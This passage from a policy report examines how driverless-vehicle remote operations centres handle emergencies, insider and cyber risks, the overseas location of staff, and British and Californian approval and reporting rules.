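The power to immobilise a car would probably not have helped the pedestrian, because the car was already moving when remote staff looked. She needed the car to stay where it was after hitting her. None of California's new emergency duties requires this, so a company has to claim it in its safety case and test it. The general standard has become more relevant, though, because the California DMV must now be satisfied that an ADS poses no unreasonable risk of "exacerbating injury" as well as of causing it.

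The rules on information would have made more difference. The description of the safety case must now explain how the company reports a crash internally and externally, collects the data and supports the people involved. Under this rule, Cruise would have had to explain how a contractor's photographs reach the person who briefs the regulator. The department can also demand video of an incident, and can shorten the deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard. It can suspend a company's permit if any of the company's submissions contains misleading information.

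The compulsory crash recording covers at least the 30 seconds before a collision, so it may miss what happens afterwards, as the dragging did. A company should therefore keep recording until the car has stood still for some time, and notify the incident desk as soon as the video is ready.

### A fire scene that vehicles must leave

Now suppose the fire service asks the example fleet to keep out of the streets around a burning warehouse.

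| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the line and read back the place and duration | Incident desk | 30 seconds to answer (California) |
| Mark the area and send the instruction to the fleet | Dispatcher | 2 minutes from the message (California) |
| Check the area against the message | Second dispatcher | 1 minute after sending |
| Drive out, or stop if the way out crosses a hose or a cordon | ADS, with an assistant's help if necessary | 5 minutes |
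| Tell the fire service which cars are still inside | Incident desk | 6 minutes |
| Lift the restriction | Dispatcher | When the official's set time, or any extension, ends |

California gives the company two minutes to send the instruction but sets no deadline for the last car to leave the area. At 20 mph a car covers just over a kilometre in two minutes, so one that was well outside the area when the company received the message can reach the hoses before the limit expires. An assessor should therefore also ask how long it takes for all the cars to leave.

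Having a second person check the area first would prevent some mistakes but use up part of the two minutes. Here it seems better to send the instruction and check it straight afterwards, because an oversized area does little harm if it lasts only a minute. If the dispatcher has marked the wrong street, the check still catches it quickly.

A lorry may be too large or heavy to take the nearest way out. The California DMV requires remote staff to follow emergency workers' directions when a lorry needs a detour. If the detour conflicts with height, length or weight limits, the manufacturer must ensure that the lorry can park legally while somebody checks whether it can use the route. Staff must not choose a route using only a commercial map that ignores these limits.

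### A car stopped in a traffic lane

California uses the term "vehicle immobilisation" for a car that stops in a lane and cannot continue until a person retrieves or drives it. The example fleet's system description already sets some of the times below.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Look again for a way forward | ADS | After 20 seconds |
| Drive to a stopping place or, if there is none, move the request to the front of the queue | ADS and the assignment software | After 60 seconds |
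| Send a crew | Incident desk | After 3 minutes, or at once if an official calls |
| Let an official move the car, or direct it where the official wants it | Incident desk | Within 30 seconds of the official's request |
| Drive the car away or have it towed | Crew | 20 minutes after leaving the depot |

The incident desk also needs an order of priority, and the questions on California's immobilisation form provide a good one. They cover whether the car is blocking an emergency vehicle, standing on rail tracks or close to other stranded cars from the same fleet.

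A company that rules out remote driving can still move a car as an official directs, by giving the ADS a new destination or path. But if the ADS has broken down, somebody at the scene has to drive or tow the car, so the emergency services need instructions in advance. California DMV requires manufacturers to publish a plan that explains how to approach a vehicle safely, tell whether it is driving itself, disconnect the power, find and free passengers, and tow it. The manufacturer must review the plan at least once a year.

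### What Britain asks for

Britain puts most of these matters into one document. The Department for Transport requires an operator in its pilot scheme to have an incident management plan, which should cover:

- how the operator detects an incident, and what it does in different scenarios
- an emergency contact for the police, fire and ambulance services
- how they can get into a vehicle, secure it and stop it from moving
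- how to move it in an emergency, even if it is damaged
- how to free trapped passengers, with details of the electrical system
- how passengers reach their destination afterwards
- how everybody can work safely around the vehicle after an incident
- how the operator cooperates with investigators, and whom it must notify by when

Assessors read the plan and then visit the operator before the service starts. The first report on a serious event is due within 24 hours "from knowledge of the occurrence". The plan should define when that knowledge begins, because people may learn of an event at different times. In the Cruise case, a contractor had some idea within minutes or hours that the car had dragged a pedestrian, an engineer worked it out at 3:45 am, and senior managers discussed it after 6 am. The safest rule is to count the 24 hours from when the first employee or contractor knows.

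The Department for Transport's separate guidance for the emergency services recommends a single emergency contact who is available whenever vehicles are operating or parked in a public place. Unlike California's rules, it does not specify how quickly the contact must answer. It suggests that the emergency services' procedures should cover how to keep vehicles out of an incident scene, but it gives operators no time limit for clearing the scene. The operator should also provide training and a list of number plates, since driverless vehicles don't need special markings on the outside.

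The guidance also mentions asking the operator to "remotely stop" a vehicle, which suggests that the department accepts such an order even though remote assistance must be "advice only". A police officer or firefighter who drives a vehicle manually is liable for its movements until they hand it over. They may hesitate to do this, so the operator's training should show exactly how to take control and how to confirm that the ADS has taken it back.

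### Complaints about reaching the centre

During San Francisco's 2025 power cut, emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo, more than 100 times California's new limit. Waymo later promised a software update that may reduce the number of stranded cars, but the update does not add staff to answer calls.

In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee reports hearing about "disjointed interactions with emergency services". It also heard no convincing proposals for protecting passengers during an assault, a medical emergency or coercion. Driverless passenger services had not yet started in London, so the committee could not judge how well British operators answer emergency calls in service. It wants Transport for London, whose consent such services need, to insist on clear plans.

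Passenger emergencies need their own instructions. Stopping at once may be right if a passenger is having a seizure and an ambulance can reach the car, but it may be wrong if the passenger is trying to get away from an attacker outside.

### Testing the plan with a drill

The California DMV requires companies to explain, in the description of their safety case, how they test their incident response plans. It gives simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises as examples. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident. They may discover that two people each expect the other to call the ambulance, but they cannot find out whether the telephone line is fast enough without making real calls and using the real software.

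The example fleet could combine all three situations in one evening. A fire dispatcher sends a practice geofencing message, an officer tries to move a car that has stopped beside a hydrant, and a dummy lies under another car on a closed road. Staff know that drills happen but not when. The company sets the pass marks beforehand, and the record might include these invented results:

| Test | Pass mark | Result | Action |
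|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the emergency line | 30 seconds | 14 seconds | None |
| Find the car from "by the hydrant on Mill Street" | 30 seconds | 95 seconds | Add a street search; repeat in two weeks |
| Send the instruction to the fleet | 2 minutes | 1 minute 50 seconds | Shorten the form; repeat in two weeks |
| Clear the area | 5 minutes | 11 minutes; one car was stuck behind a fire engine | Let the incident desk hold cars in place |
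| Understand the officer through the car beside a running pump | First attempt | Third attempt | Fit a better microphone |
| Tell the person who briefs the regulator that the car moved after the impact | 30 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes | Send crew photographs straight to the incident desk |

The last test is a drill based on the Cruise case. The only clue is a mark on the road in one of the crew's photographs, and the observers time how long it takes the right person to learn of it.

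To count as evidence, the record should also include the version of the plan and the software, who was on duty, and how many real requests were waiting at the time. The company should keep the call recordings and computer logs, and ask the fire and police observers to sign their own accounts of what happened. For each fault, it should name a person responsible for the repair and set a date for the repeat test.

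One fast answer is weak evidence that the line will always be answered quickly. The company can add short, unannounced test calls throughout the year, including at night and during surges. If none of 60 such calls is answered late, the true share of late answers is probably below 5%.

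## Protecting the centre and deciding where it may be

Drills show whether staff can do their jobs, but not whether everybody at a workstation is entitled to be there and means well. If somebody steals an assistant's login or bribes the assistant, the error rates in the safety argument no longer apply. In the example fleet, an honest assistant gets about one safety-relevant question in a hundred wrong, but a malicious one can answer all of them wrongly, including those where the car cannot detect the mistake.

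### How much harm one login can do

A dangerous taxi driver controls one car, but the number of cars a dangerous worker in a remote centre can affect depends on their role. Each of the example fleet's 12 assistants answers about 83 requests an hour, of which about one in a hundred is safety-relevant. Over seven hours, a malicious assistant could therefore give about six dangerous answers. Software assigns the requests, so the assistant cannot choose a victim, and a second assistant must agree before a car passes a possible school bus.

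A dispatcher can set destinations and areas to avoid for all 1,000 cars, despite never answering questions about traffic lights. One false entry could send hundreds of cars into the street outside a hospital. Each would drive there carefully and legally, because the destination isn't dangerous for a single car.

Buildings and servers also concentrate risk. An intruder who takes over one of the fleet's two sites controls about half of the answers to vehicles' requests, and one who takes over the software that assigns those requests may control all the answers. The surest protection is to leave a capability out of the system, as Aurora did with remote driving, because an intruder with a stolen login then can't use it.

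### Rating each role

The role-by-role risk assessment that the Department for Transport expects for a British pilot also covers depots and customer support offices. The department leaves the rating scale to the company, and three levels are probably enough:

- Low: the person can see data or talk to passengers but cannot change what a vehicle does.
- Medium: the person can influence one vehicle at a time, and the ADS or a colleague can refuse.
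- High: the person can affect several vehicles at once, drive one, or switch off a safeguard.

A role's risk rating should depend on what the account permits, whatever the job title. If assistants can open the dispatchers' map to see where the fleet is, and the software also lets them edit it, their role is high risk.

Someone in a role with a low rating can still do harm. A passenger agent may overhear private conversations and know where somebody travelling alone gets out. The department suggests standards such as BS 7858, a British code for staff screening, for call-centre employees who handle personal data.

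### Matching the safeguards to the rating

The department suggests identity and criminal record checks for operational staff, and may ask for further checks where one person has a lot of influence over a vehicle. Because these checks cover only a person's past, they cannot identify an employee who will later run up debts or receive threats, so the company also has to limit what anybody can do alone.

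Where health affects safety, a UK-registered doctor should examine the employee. The operator confirms that the examination took place but need not hand over the report. The operator also needs a fatigue plan and a policy on drugs and alcohol. According to McNamara, 45% of Waymo's assistants take a random drug and alcohol test every three months. If each selection is independent, about one assistant in eleven goes a year without one. That may be acceptable for a medium-risk role, but a company could easily test its few high-risk staff more often.

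Access control covers both the building and the software. The department's list includes electronic records of who enters secure areas and systems, escorts for cleaners and visitors, and cameras sharp enough to identify a person. Waymo bans personal phones from the operations floor and requires a physical security device as well as a password. Each account gives access only to the functions its owner is certified to use, and account holders cannot access the system that enforces this limit.

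The site needs alarms for when nobody is there, and plans for continuing or shutting down safely after a fire, flood or power cut. The operator should also consider the local crime risk and the quality of the connections.

Encryption stops outsiders from reading messages on the network, but the car also has to verify who sent them. Waymo and May Mobility use connections in which both ends prove their identity. May Mobility's system also has controls against executing expired instructions. Without them, an attacker might record a genuine "go" and send it again at the next red light. Tesla reports that its security framework for vehicles is certified under ISO 21434. This is useful evidence about the cars, but it does not show how well the company protects the centre.

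### The Cyber Assessment Framework

To assess the operator's own computer security, the Department for Transport uses the Cyber Assessment Framework. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote it for organisations that run essential services, such as electricity and water. It has four objectives, which it divides into 14 principles and then into several dozen outcomes. The entries for the example fleet are invented:

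| Objective | What the operator has to show | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Managing security risk | Who is responsible, which systems matter and which suppliers they depend on | One director is responsible for the risk at both sites, including the contractor's |
| Protecting against cyber attack | Only the right people and devices have access, and systems are hard to break into | Administrators close a leaver's account within an hour |
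| Detecting cyber security events | Somebody notices suspicious activity in time | An alarm sounds if one account is active at both sites |
| Minimising the impact of incidents | The operator can respond, recover and learn | Staff rehearse cutting off a dispatcher's account and restoring the map from a clean copy |

For each outcome, the framework lists indicators of good practice, and the operator judges whether the outcome is achieved, partly achieved or not achieved. A self-assessment should therefore contain a judgement, the reasons for it, the evidence and a plan to close any gap. The example fleet's entry on powerful accounts might give the rating "partly achieved", because every administrator has a separate login but the contractor's site still shares one emergency password. The entry would also name the person who must replace the password and give the date by which it must be done.

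The framework is not a checklist with a total score, and the department's guidance does not state which outcomes a pilot must achieve. An applicant should agree the required outcomes with the Vehicle Certification Agency, which supplies the template, before spending months on the answers.

The obvious weakness is that the operator assesses its own work. The department can ask for more evidence, such as a diagram of how data flow between the vehicle and the centre. The operator could also hire testers to attack the centre, once from outside and once from an ordinary assistant's account. The second test is more informative for a safety case because it shows whether someone with a medium role can gain the access of a high one.

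The operator has 72 hours to send a first report of a successful or suspected attack, and 30 days to send a fuller one. An attack that causes a crash also starts the 24-hour limit for safety reports, so the security team and the incident desk need to tell each other about it at once.

### Two roles in the example fleet

Applied to an assistant and a dispatcher, the procedure might give these results:

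| | Assistant | Dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of one account | One car at a time | All 1,000 cars |
| Worst deliberate act | Answers "green" at a red light | Sends the fleet into one street |
| Rating | Medium | High |
| Vetting | Identity, criminal record and driving record | Identity and criminal record, repeated every year |
| Fitness | Medical examination, including eyesight and colour vision; random drug tests | Medical examination; more frequent drug tests |
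| Working hours | A break after every 75 minutes | The same, with two dispatchers always on duty |
| Access | Only the request that the software assigns | Small changes alone; large ones with a colleague's approval |
| Site | Either operations floor | A separate locked room at each site |
| Network | A managed computer without email or web access | The same, plus a log that dispatchers cannot alter |

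A company that thinks only about driving skill would probably rank these roles the other way round, since the assistant is the one who interprets traffic.

The table's row on access requires a change to the emergency plan. At a fire scene, one dispatcher sends the instruction and a second checks it straight afterwards. This is adequate for honest mistakes, but a malicious instruction could move cars more than 500 metres at 20 mph in the minute before the check. The fleet could let one dispatcher close an area of up to one square kilometre, but require a second person's approval before closing a larger area or sending more than 20 cars to the same place. Most emergency closures would still be sent immediately.

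An administrator who can change permissions is more dangerous than an assistant or a dispatcher, because they could give an assistant's account a dispatcher's powers or create an account for somebody who doesn't exist. Administrators may work far from the centre and never appear on its staff list, so the risk assessment has to start from a list of accounts as well as a list of jobs.

### Waymo's assistants in the Philippines

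The location of remote staff became a political issue in the United States in February 2026. Senator Markey (2026) complained in a letter to Waymo's two chief executives that companies had published little about their remote staff, including whether they worked in the country. Axios reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing the next day that some of the company's remote staff were in the Philippines. The Republican congressman Buddy Carter (2026) then wrote to the transport secretary, urging him to investigate foreign-based staff.

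Senator Markey warned in letters that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", according to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey later added that such centres may be subject to foreign law instead of American rules on data and security. It found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with staff abroad.

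McNamara replied that about half of Waymo's assistants were in the Philippines, working for contractors under Waymo's direct supervision. The assistants there need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and at least upper-intermediate English, and they learn the road rules of the places they serve. The Event Response Team, which handles crashes and the police, is entirely in the United States. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team could move a stopped car.

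"Driver-like control" therefore overstates what an intruder in the Philippines would gain, if the accounts there have only the powers Waymo describes. The intruder could still give false answers, but so could an intruder in Arizona.

### Whether a foreign licence is enough

California's current rules require a remote assistant to hold a valid driving licence, and the manufacturer to record which jurisdiction issued it. The licence apparently need not be Californian, since there would otherwise be no reason to record the jurisdiction. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) also reports that Senator Cortese, who wrote the state's new law on remote staffing, complained that remote operators did not need a Californian licence.

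A foreign licence is probably enough, but "jurisdiction" might mean only another American state, so a company that depends on a foreign licence should ask the department to confirm in writing that it is acceptable.

### The arguments for and against keeping centres at home

Markey's office argues that a foreign licence cannot replace an American driving test, because the rules of the road differ. This is a fair concern, since a Philippine test is unlikely to cover American school-bus law. But the assistant who wrongly answered "No" in the Austin case was in Michigan. One case cannot show which site makes more mistakes, but a company could find out by having experts review 3,000 safety-relevant answers from each of two sites. Error rates of 1% and 2% would produce about 30 and 60 mistakes, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

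A driving licence is only a rough guide to what somebody knows. Motional told Markey's office that a few of its remote staff have no licence because a physical disability prevents them from getting one. Such a disability need not affect their ability to understand a street scene on a screen.

Enforcement is a stronger reason to keep some staff in the country where the vehicles operate. If a remote driver abroad kills somebody, the police cannot simply arrest or question the driver. When remote staff only advise the vehicle, the authorities can act against the company that holds the permit, and British permit holders remain responsible for their contractors. Australia's National Transport Commission has considered a duty for remote operation, and the regulator would also need to be able to act against whichever company bears it. Staff in the country may still not cooperate, as Cruise's investigators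 found with two assistants in Arizona.

Staff need a better command of the local language to handle a call from a firefighter beside a noisy pump than to answer a question about traffic cones. A company can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by keeping police and passenger calls in the country where the vehicles operate, or test applicants' comprehension by playing them recordings of real emergency calls.

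The objection about delay is weaker, because the extra delay from abroad matters for remote driving but hardly matters when staff only advise the car. Markey's office points out that Waymo's delay is two-thirds longer from abroad, but the difference is a tenth of a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres.

Supporters and opponents of foreign sites both cite resilience. McNamara argues that sites far apart are harder to disable together. FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators* quotes the lorry company's policy chief, Brian Moore, as saying that a resilient supply chain needs these jobs to stay in the United States. A foreign site protects against a local power cut or storm, but Waymo would lose about half of its assistants at once if the connection to that country failed or its government closed the site. The safety case has to show either that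 the remaining staff could cope or how many cars the company would withdraw.

Lower wages are presumably part of the attraction, and the savings could pay for more people on duty. Assistants in Manila can also cover the American night during their normal waking hours, since 2 am in San Francisco is late afternoon there. However, unions and some companies want the jobs at home, and Tesla's letter to Markey mentions American jobs as well as safety. None of this is evidence about how well the staff answer.

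### What the rules and proposals cover

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, advised the British government in *Remote Driving* (2023) to prohibit remote driving from outside Great Britain, at least until an international agreement deals with accountability and enforcement. The ban would not cover assistants who only advise. But the commission, like BSI, considers it driving to watch the road in order to intervene at once, so the ban would apply to an overseas centre whose staff did this.

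The Department for Transport's pilot guidance does not require the centre to be in Britain. An overseas operator might still struggle to have its staff examined by UK-registered doctors, and would have to check that sending video of passengers and streets abroad complied with data protection law.

California narrowed its plans considerably. As it stood in April 2026, Cortese's bill would have required assistants, remote drivers and roadside technicians to be in the United States and to hold a Californian licence, with a penalty of $5,000 for each violation. The Reason Foundation called the licence rule an arbitrary geographic restriction. The rule would have been awkward even for American centres, because drivers normally hold a licence from only one state, and Waymo's domestic assistants work in Arizona and Michigan.

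Legal 500 reports that the signed law applies the location rule only to remote drivers, who must be in the United States and hold a licence valid for driving in California. The rule doesn't ban Waymo's foreign staff as long as they only advise, though Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) could give that impression by mentioning them in the same paragraph as the rule. Tesla, which allows remote driving, already has all its operators in the United States.

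A federal bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, goes further for lorries and buses. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) quotes a clause that would keep "all remote assistants, driverless operations dispatchers, and remote drivers" in the United States or its territories. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, describe the clause more narrowly, as covering dispatchers and people who perform some of the driving task. They add that time spent monitoring a driverless lorry would count towards the legal limit on driving hours.

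Despite that title, only a House committee passed the bill, by 62 votes to 2. The full House never voted on it, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) expects negotiations to move to the next Congress, which may start afresh. The law that Markey's office has announced would also cover where remote staff are located.

| Rule or proposal | Remote drivers | Remote assistants | Dispatchers | Status |
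|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law Commission | In Great Britain, until an international agreement | Outside the proposed ban | Outside the proposed ban | Advice, 2023 |
| British pilot guidance | Not allowed in pilots | No location rule | No location rule | In use |
| California, April 2026 version | In the US | In the US | Not named | Replaced |
| California, as signed | In the US | No location rule | No location rule | In force from July 2028 |
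| BUILD America 250 Act | In the US | In the US, by the quoted wording | In the US | No full House vote |

Of these, only the federal bill names dispatchers, although dispatchers in the example fleet can affect far more vehicles at once than assistants can. California's signed law would prevent the fleet from using a remote driver abroad to move one car at walking pace, but would allow it to employ a dispatcher abroad who can redirect all 1,000 cars.

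## How British and Californian authorities judge a centre

Suppose that the example fleet's operator also makes its own cars and wants to run 1,000 of them in a British city and another 1,000 in a Californian one. Most of the facts about the centre are the same in both applications. The two authorities handle them very differently, and only the British one plans to send somebody to look at the centre before launch. The rules of the Department for Transport and the California DMV lead to these stages:

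| Stage | Britain, pilot scheme | California, deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | Talks with three public bodies about the vehicle, the ADS, supporting organisations and commercial plans | At least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads across the intended operational design domain |
| First check | A preliminary assessment, which may include a demonstration of the ADS | The DMV reports missing items within 30 business days |
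| Main review | For the ADS, an audit, the safety case and spot tests; for the operator, documents and a site visit | The description of the safety case, with outside experts if the DMV wants them |
| Local authorities | Must consent to a taxi-like service | Receive written notice |
| Result | A vehicle order, a listing and, for passenger services, a permit of about 12 to 18 months | A permit with no end date |

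### Britain's two agencies

The three bodies are the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which approves vehicles; the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests and inspects lorries; and the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government policy unit.

A car with nobody in it breaks some British vehicle regulations, including one against leaving a vehicle unattended. It therefore needs a vehicle special order, an exemption that the Vehicle Certification Agency issues on the transport secretary's behalf. The order identifies each vehicle it covers and sets conditions specific to the deployment. The transport secretary must also list the cars as able to drive themselves safely.

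Broadly, the VCA judges the ADS and the DVSA judges the operator. The ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and must perform the whole dynamic driving task without anyone controlling or monitoring it. Assessors audit the company's processes, examine the safety case, and then check the company's evidence by running their own tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation.

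It is less clear which agency judges remote assistance. The department names the DVSA as responsible for staff and site security and for the passenger permit, but it names no agency for the operator requirements on assistance. The VCA issues the order that depends on those requirements. An operator should find out in the first meetings who will judge its remote assistants' answers.

### What the operator has to show

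Three of the operator requirements concern the centre's daily work:

| The operator must | Evidence on paper | Evidence in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and respond to faults in the ADS and the vehicle during journeys | Policies, procedures and response plans | Assessors watch staff carry them out on site |
| Detect and respond to problems with passengers or loads | Details of the monitoring systems | A demonstration |
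| Use suitable remote assistance and introduce it safely | Response plans, link performance, fallback and system tests | A practical check that assistance is limited to advice |

The assessors read the documents, then visit the operator to confirm that it does what the documents describe. They also look at who is responsible for safety, how the operator controls its risks, and how it checks its own performance.

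Because the visit takes place before launch, the centre may have no real requests to answer. Watching twelve assistants carefully handle three practice requests is little evidence of how they would cope with heavy demand, such as on a wet Friday evening. The assessor could ask the operator to replay a busy hour of recorded requests at the workstations, followed by the five-minute surge.

An assessor also needs to do more than confirm that the workstation can only advise the car and has no steering control. Advice alone can send a car through a red light, so the assessor needs to test the effect of each kind of message separately.

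### The passenger permit

A taxi or bus service, unlike a driverless lorry, also needs an automated passenger services permit from the DVSA. The DVSA can work on the permit while the VCA assesses the order, and an operator that applies for both needs to submit shared evidence only once.

The application includes a deployment safety plan, which covers the risks of carrying passengers. It must show how the centre's staff support passengers during an incident, talk them through an evacuation and respond if somebody threatens a passenger or interferes with the car. The plan must also name any contractors and state how the operator checks their work and what happens if a contractor fails.

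The DVSA then visits the operation, inspects the vehicles and consults the police, other emergency services and traffic authorities. For a taxi-like service, the DVSA also needs the consent of each local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London (TfL). If TfL refuses, the DVSA cannot issue the permit for London, however good the centre is.

### The licence planned for late 2027

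The pilot scheme is a temporary arrangement until the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes effect, which the government plans for the second half of 2027. An "authorised self-driving entity" will then be responsible for how a vehicle drives, and a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" will oversee journeys in which nobody on board is in charge. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, makes the operator responsible for detecting and responding to problems during those journeys.

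The operator would therefore hold its own licence, whereas a pilot operator meets requirements attached to an order for vehicles. The licence could cover deliveries and road sweeping as well as taxis. Passenger permits could last up to five years.

It isn't yet clear what the licence will require of a centre. The latest consultation, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* of June 2026, concerns the test that a vehicle must pass to count as self-driving. Some people had suggested extending the principles to third-party providers, which might have covered contracted centres. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, welcomes the narrow scope in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, but requests a public map of where the wider rules deal with each major concern. An entry for wrong answers from remote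 staff would be very useful.

techUK expects the consultation on the remaining rules around the turn of the year. The government had promised it for the second half of 2026, according to TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched*. That leaves at most a year to consult on the operator licence, write the regulations and license the first companies.

### California's review of the description

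In California the operator must complete at least 50,000 test miles before it can apply, but that distance provides very little evidence about the centre. If the example fleet's test cars average 12.5 mph, they cover it in 4,000 hours and send about 4,000 requests, of which about 40 are safety-relevant. At an error rate of 1%, the operator would expect fewer than one wrong answer to those 40 requests, so having none would be unsurprising even if the rate were 2%.

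The application also includes a year's data on crashes, hard braking and vehicle immobilisations, but the review of the centre depends mainly on the description of the safety case. Once the application is complete, the California DMV has 30 business days to send a notice of correction if its contents are deficient. The company can correct and resubmit the application, but it expires if the department has not approved it within a year of the first submission. The department must also give 30 days' public notice before it approves an application for driverless vehicles. To carry passengers for a fare, the company needs a separate permit from the California Public Utilities Commission.

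The department may consult outside experts, but the rules do not specify when it should. It would be sensible to do so whenever a safety case relies on staff answering correctly. The expert should then be someone who studies human performance, since an engineer who can judge a braking test may know little about how attention fades during a shift. The deployment rules do not require anyone to visit the centre.

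### Questions and restrictions after launch

After launch, the department has two ways to demand information about an incident. It can issue a preliminary information notice after a credible report from the public, including one on a public website. It can issue a request for information about incidents that involved a breach of the rules or driving outside the operational design domain. In both cases the department can make the manufacturer identify every incident of the same type. If a passer-by posts a video of a car running a red light, the operator could have to find every similar case. It can do this only if its logs connect each answer with what the car did next.

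If a problem does not justify suspending the permit, the department can restrict it. The rules list a smaller daily fleet, fewer areas or road types, limits on weather or hours, and a test driver or support person in the vehicle. They do not mention speed, but the list is not exhaustive, so a speed limit seems possible.

If the department finds an imminent hazard, the restriction takes effect at once. The manufacturer has five days to request a hearing and must get one within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. It ends when the manufacturer's data satisfy the department that the problem is solved.

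The department used this kind of measure in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's cars from motorways. Several had driven into roadworks, including three on 5 November, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. An investigator would want to know whether any of these cars had sent a request for help first. If an assistant misread a closure, the ban reduces the danger, but the same assistant still answers questions about closed city streets.

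### Inside the safety case or beside it

California assesses remote operations as part of the safety case, while Britain mostly assesses them separately, as requirements for the operator. The difference matters most when remote staff give a vehicle a wrong answer.

A remote assistant might answer "green" when the light is red. A Californian safety case has to cover both the assistants' training and the behaviour of the ADS, so one reader can check whether the claims about them are consistent. In Britain, the assessors of the ADS could treat the error as the operator's responsibility, because the ADS is supposed to drive without help, while the operator's assessors could treat it as a matter for the ADS, because the assistant only gave advice. Both teams would have followed their own requirements, but neither would have tested whether the car acts on the wrong answer.

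This gap is avoidable. The Department for Transport requires system-level tests of remote assistance, and its cyber security review covers whether remote services could endanger vehicles. The two agencies could also run one test together, in which an assistant at a real workstation deliberately sends a wrong "green" to a car on a test track.

Californian authorities can miss poor practice behind a good description. A company may write that its assistants rewind the video before answering a question about a school bus, and all of them may have learned to do so, but half may skip this step on a busy night. British assessors could discover this by watching the assistants work under a realistic load.

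Britain's approach can also give operators a reason to write a stand-alone argument for cars that partly depend on their assistants. Because the ADS must drive unmonitored and staff may only advise, an operator may fear that its application will be rejected if it admits any reliance on correct answers from staff. The agencies could reduce this pressure by stating, before an operator applies, that they will consider a reliance argument for particular questions on its merits.

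### Reports and changes in the first year

Once the cars are in service, the authorities learn about the centre mainly from reports. Both systems deal well with crashes, but some of the centre's other failures may never reach the Californian regulator:

| Event in the example fleet | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong "green" sends a car through a red light, and nobody is hurt | Probably a "dangerous occurrence", due within 24 hours | No routine report, unless a police officer issues a notice |
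| A crew has to fetch a car from a traffic lane | Without unreasonable delay, if the car failed to reach a minimal risk condition | In the quarterly immobilisation report |
| Every car asks at once, and the last waits 37 minutes before driving on | Without unreasonable delay, if the service stopped or bad publicity is likely | No routine report |
| A new contractor takes over one site | May need a change to the passenger permit | Notice of changes to remote assistants within ten business days |
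| The number of assistants on duty falls from 12 to 10 | Needs approval first if it would have affected the decision to grant the permit | No clear duty |

The third row shows a weakness in California's figures, which include an immobilisation only if a person has to retrieve or drive the car. If all the cars in a surge eventually receive answers and drive away, the operator can truthfully report no immobilisations, even though the cars blocked streets for half an hour.

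California's quarterly report on system failures is unlikely to fill the gap. It covers failures after which a person in the driver's seat took over, so a fleet with nobody in that seat will probably have none to report.

Britain requires two sets of reports, one under the vehicle order and one under the passenger permit. Both set a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious events. The order also requires a report within 30 days and periodic reports at intervals the authorities set for each pilot. The permit's list of reportable events is more useful for the centre because it includes events that hurt nobody but could reasonably have led to a collision. A lorry operator, which has no passenger permit, would have to agree on a similar list as a condition of its order.

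The 24-hour reporting rule gives operators an incentive not to check their assistants' answers. The 24 hours start when the operator learns of an event, so an operator that checks carefully will find and report more mistakes than one that never checks. By the earlier estimate, the example fleet's cars follow about 73 wrong answers a year. If experts review a quarter of the safety-relevant answers, they will find about 18 of these. The DVSA should therefore ask how many answers each operator reviewed before comparing how many reports they made.

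Changes to the service matter as much as incidents, and the passenger permit covers more of them than the vehicle order does. The permit stops being valid if a change takes the service outside its agreed scope. Cutting the number of assistants from 12 to 10 would raise the share of requests that wait longer than ten seconds from 5% to 28%, which surely could have affected the decision to grant the permit. The operator should get the DVSA's view in writing before it changes the rota.

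Fleet growth is easier to control in Britain than in California because the British order names individual vehicles, so any car added later must be covered separately.

### Four measures of the centre

Crashes are too rare to show within a year whether a centre is getting worse. Four measures would give earlier warning, and a British operator could offer to include them in its periodic reports:

| Measure | Decision it informs | How to game it | Safeguard |
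|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest answers: the wait that 1% of requests exceed, plus the longest wait | How many people to have on duty, and when to stop new trips | Start the clock when an assistant opens the request | Use the car's clock, from the moment it asks |
| Wrong answers found on review, as a share of safety-relevant answers | Whether to retrain staff, require a second assistant or withdraw a type of question | Review easy questions, or label mistakes "unclear" | An outsider draws the sample, and "unclear" has its own count |
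| Unanswered requests, and what each car did next | Whether cars really can manage without the centre | Let the car cancel its request and count it as resolved | Count every request that ends without a person's answer |
| Link losses: how many, how long, and how many cars at once | Which streets to avoid, and whether to add a second network | Count only losses longer than a minute | Count every loss that exceeds the limits in the system description |

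The first measure should include the longest wait because percentages can hide a surge. The example fleet sends about 1.8 million requests in a quarter. On ordinary days, one request in a thousand waits longer than 42 seconds. If a surge adds 1,000 requests, most of which wait for many minutes, that figure rises only to about 49 seconds, while the longest wait rises to 37 minutes.

The number of answers to review depends on how quickly the operator wants to notice a change. At an error rate of 1%, a monthly sample of 300 safety-relevant answers contains three mistakes on average. Chance alone would produce six or more in about one month in twelve, so six mistakes would not be a reliable sign that the rate had doubled. With 1,500 answers, a doubling would be clear, because the average would rise from 15 mistakes to 30. Reviewing that many answers a month, at three minutes each, takes an expert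 two and a half hours a day.

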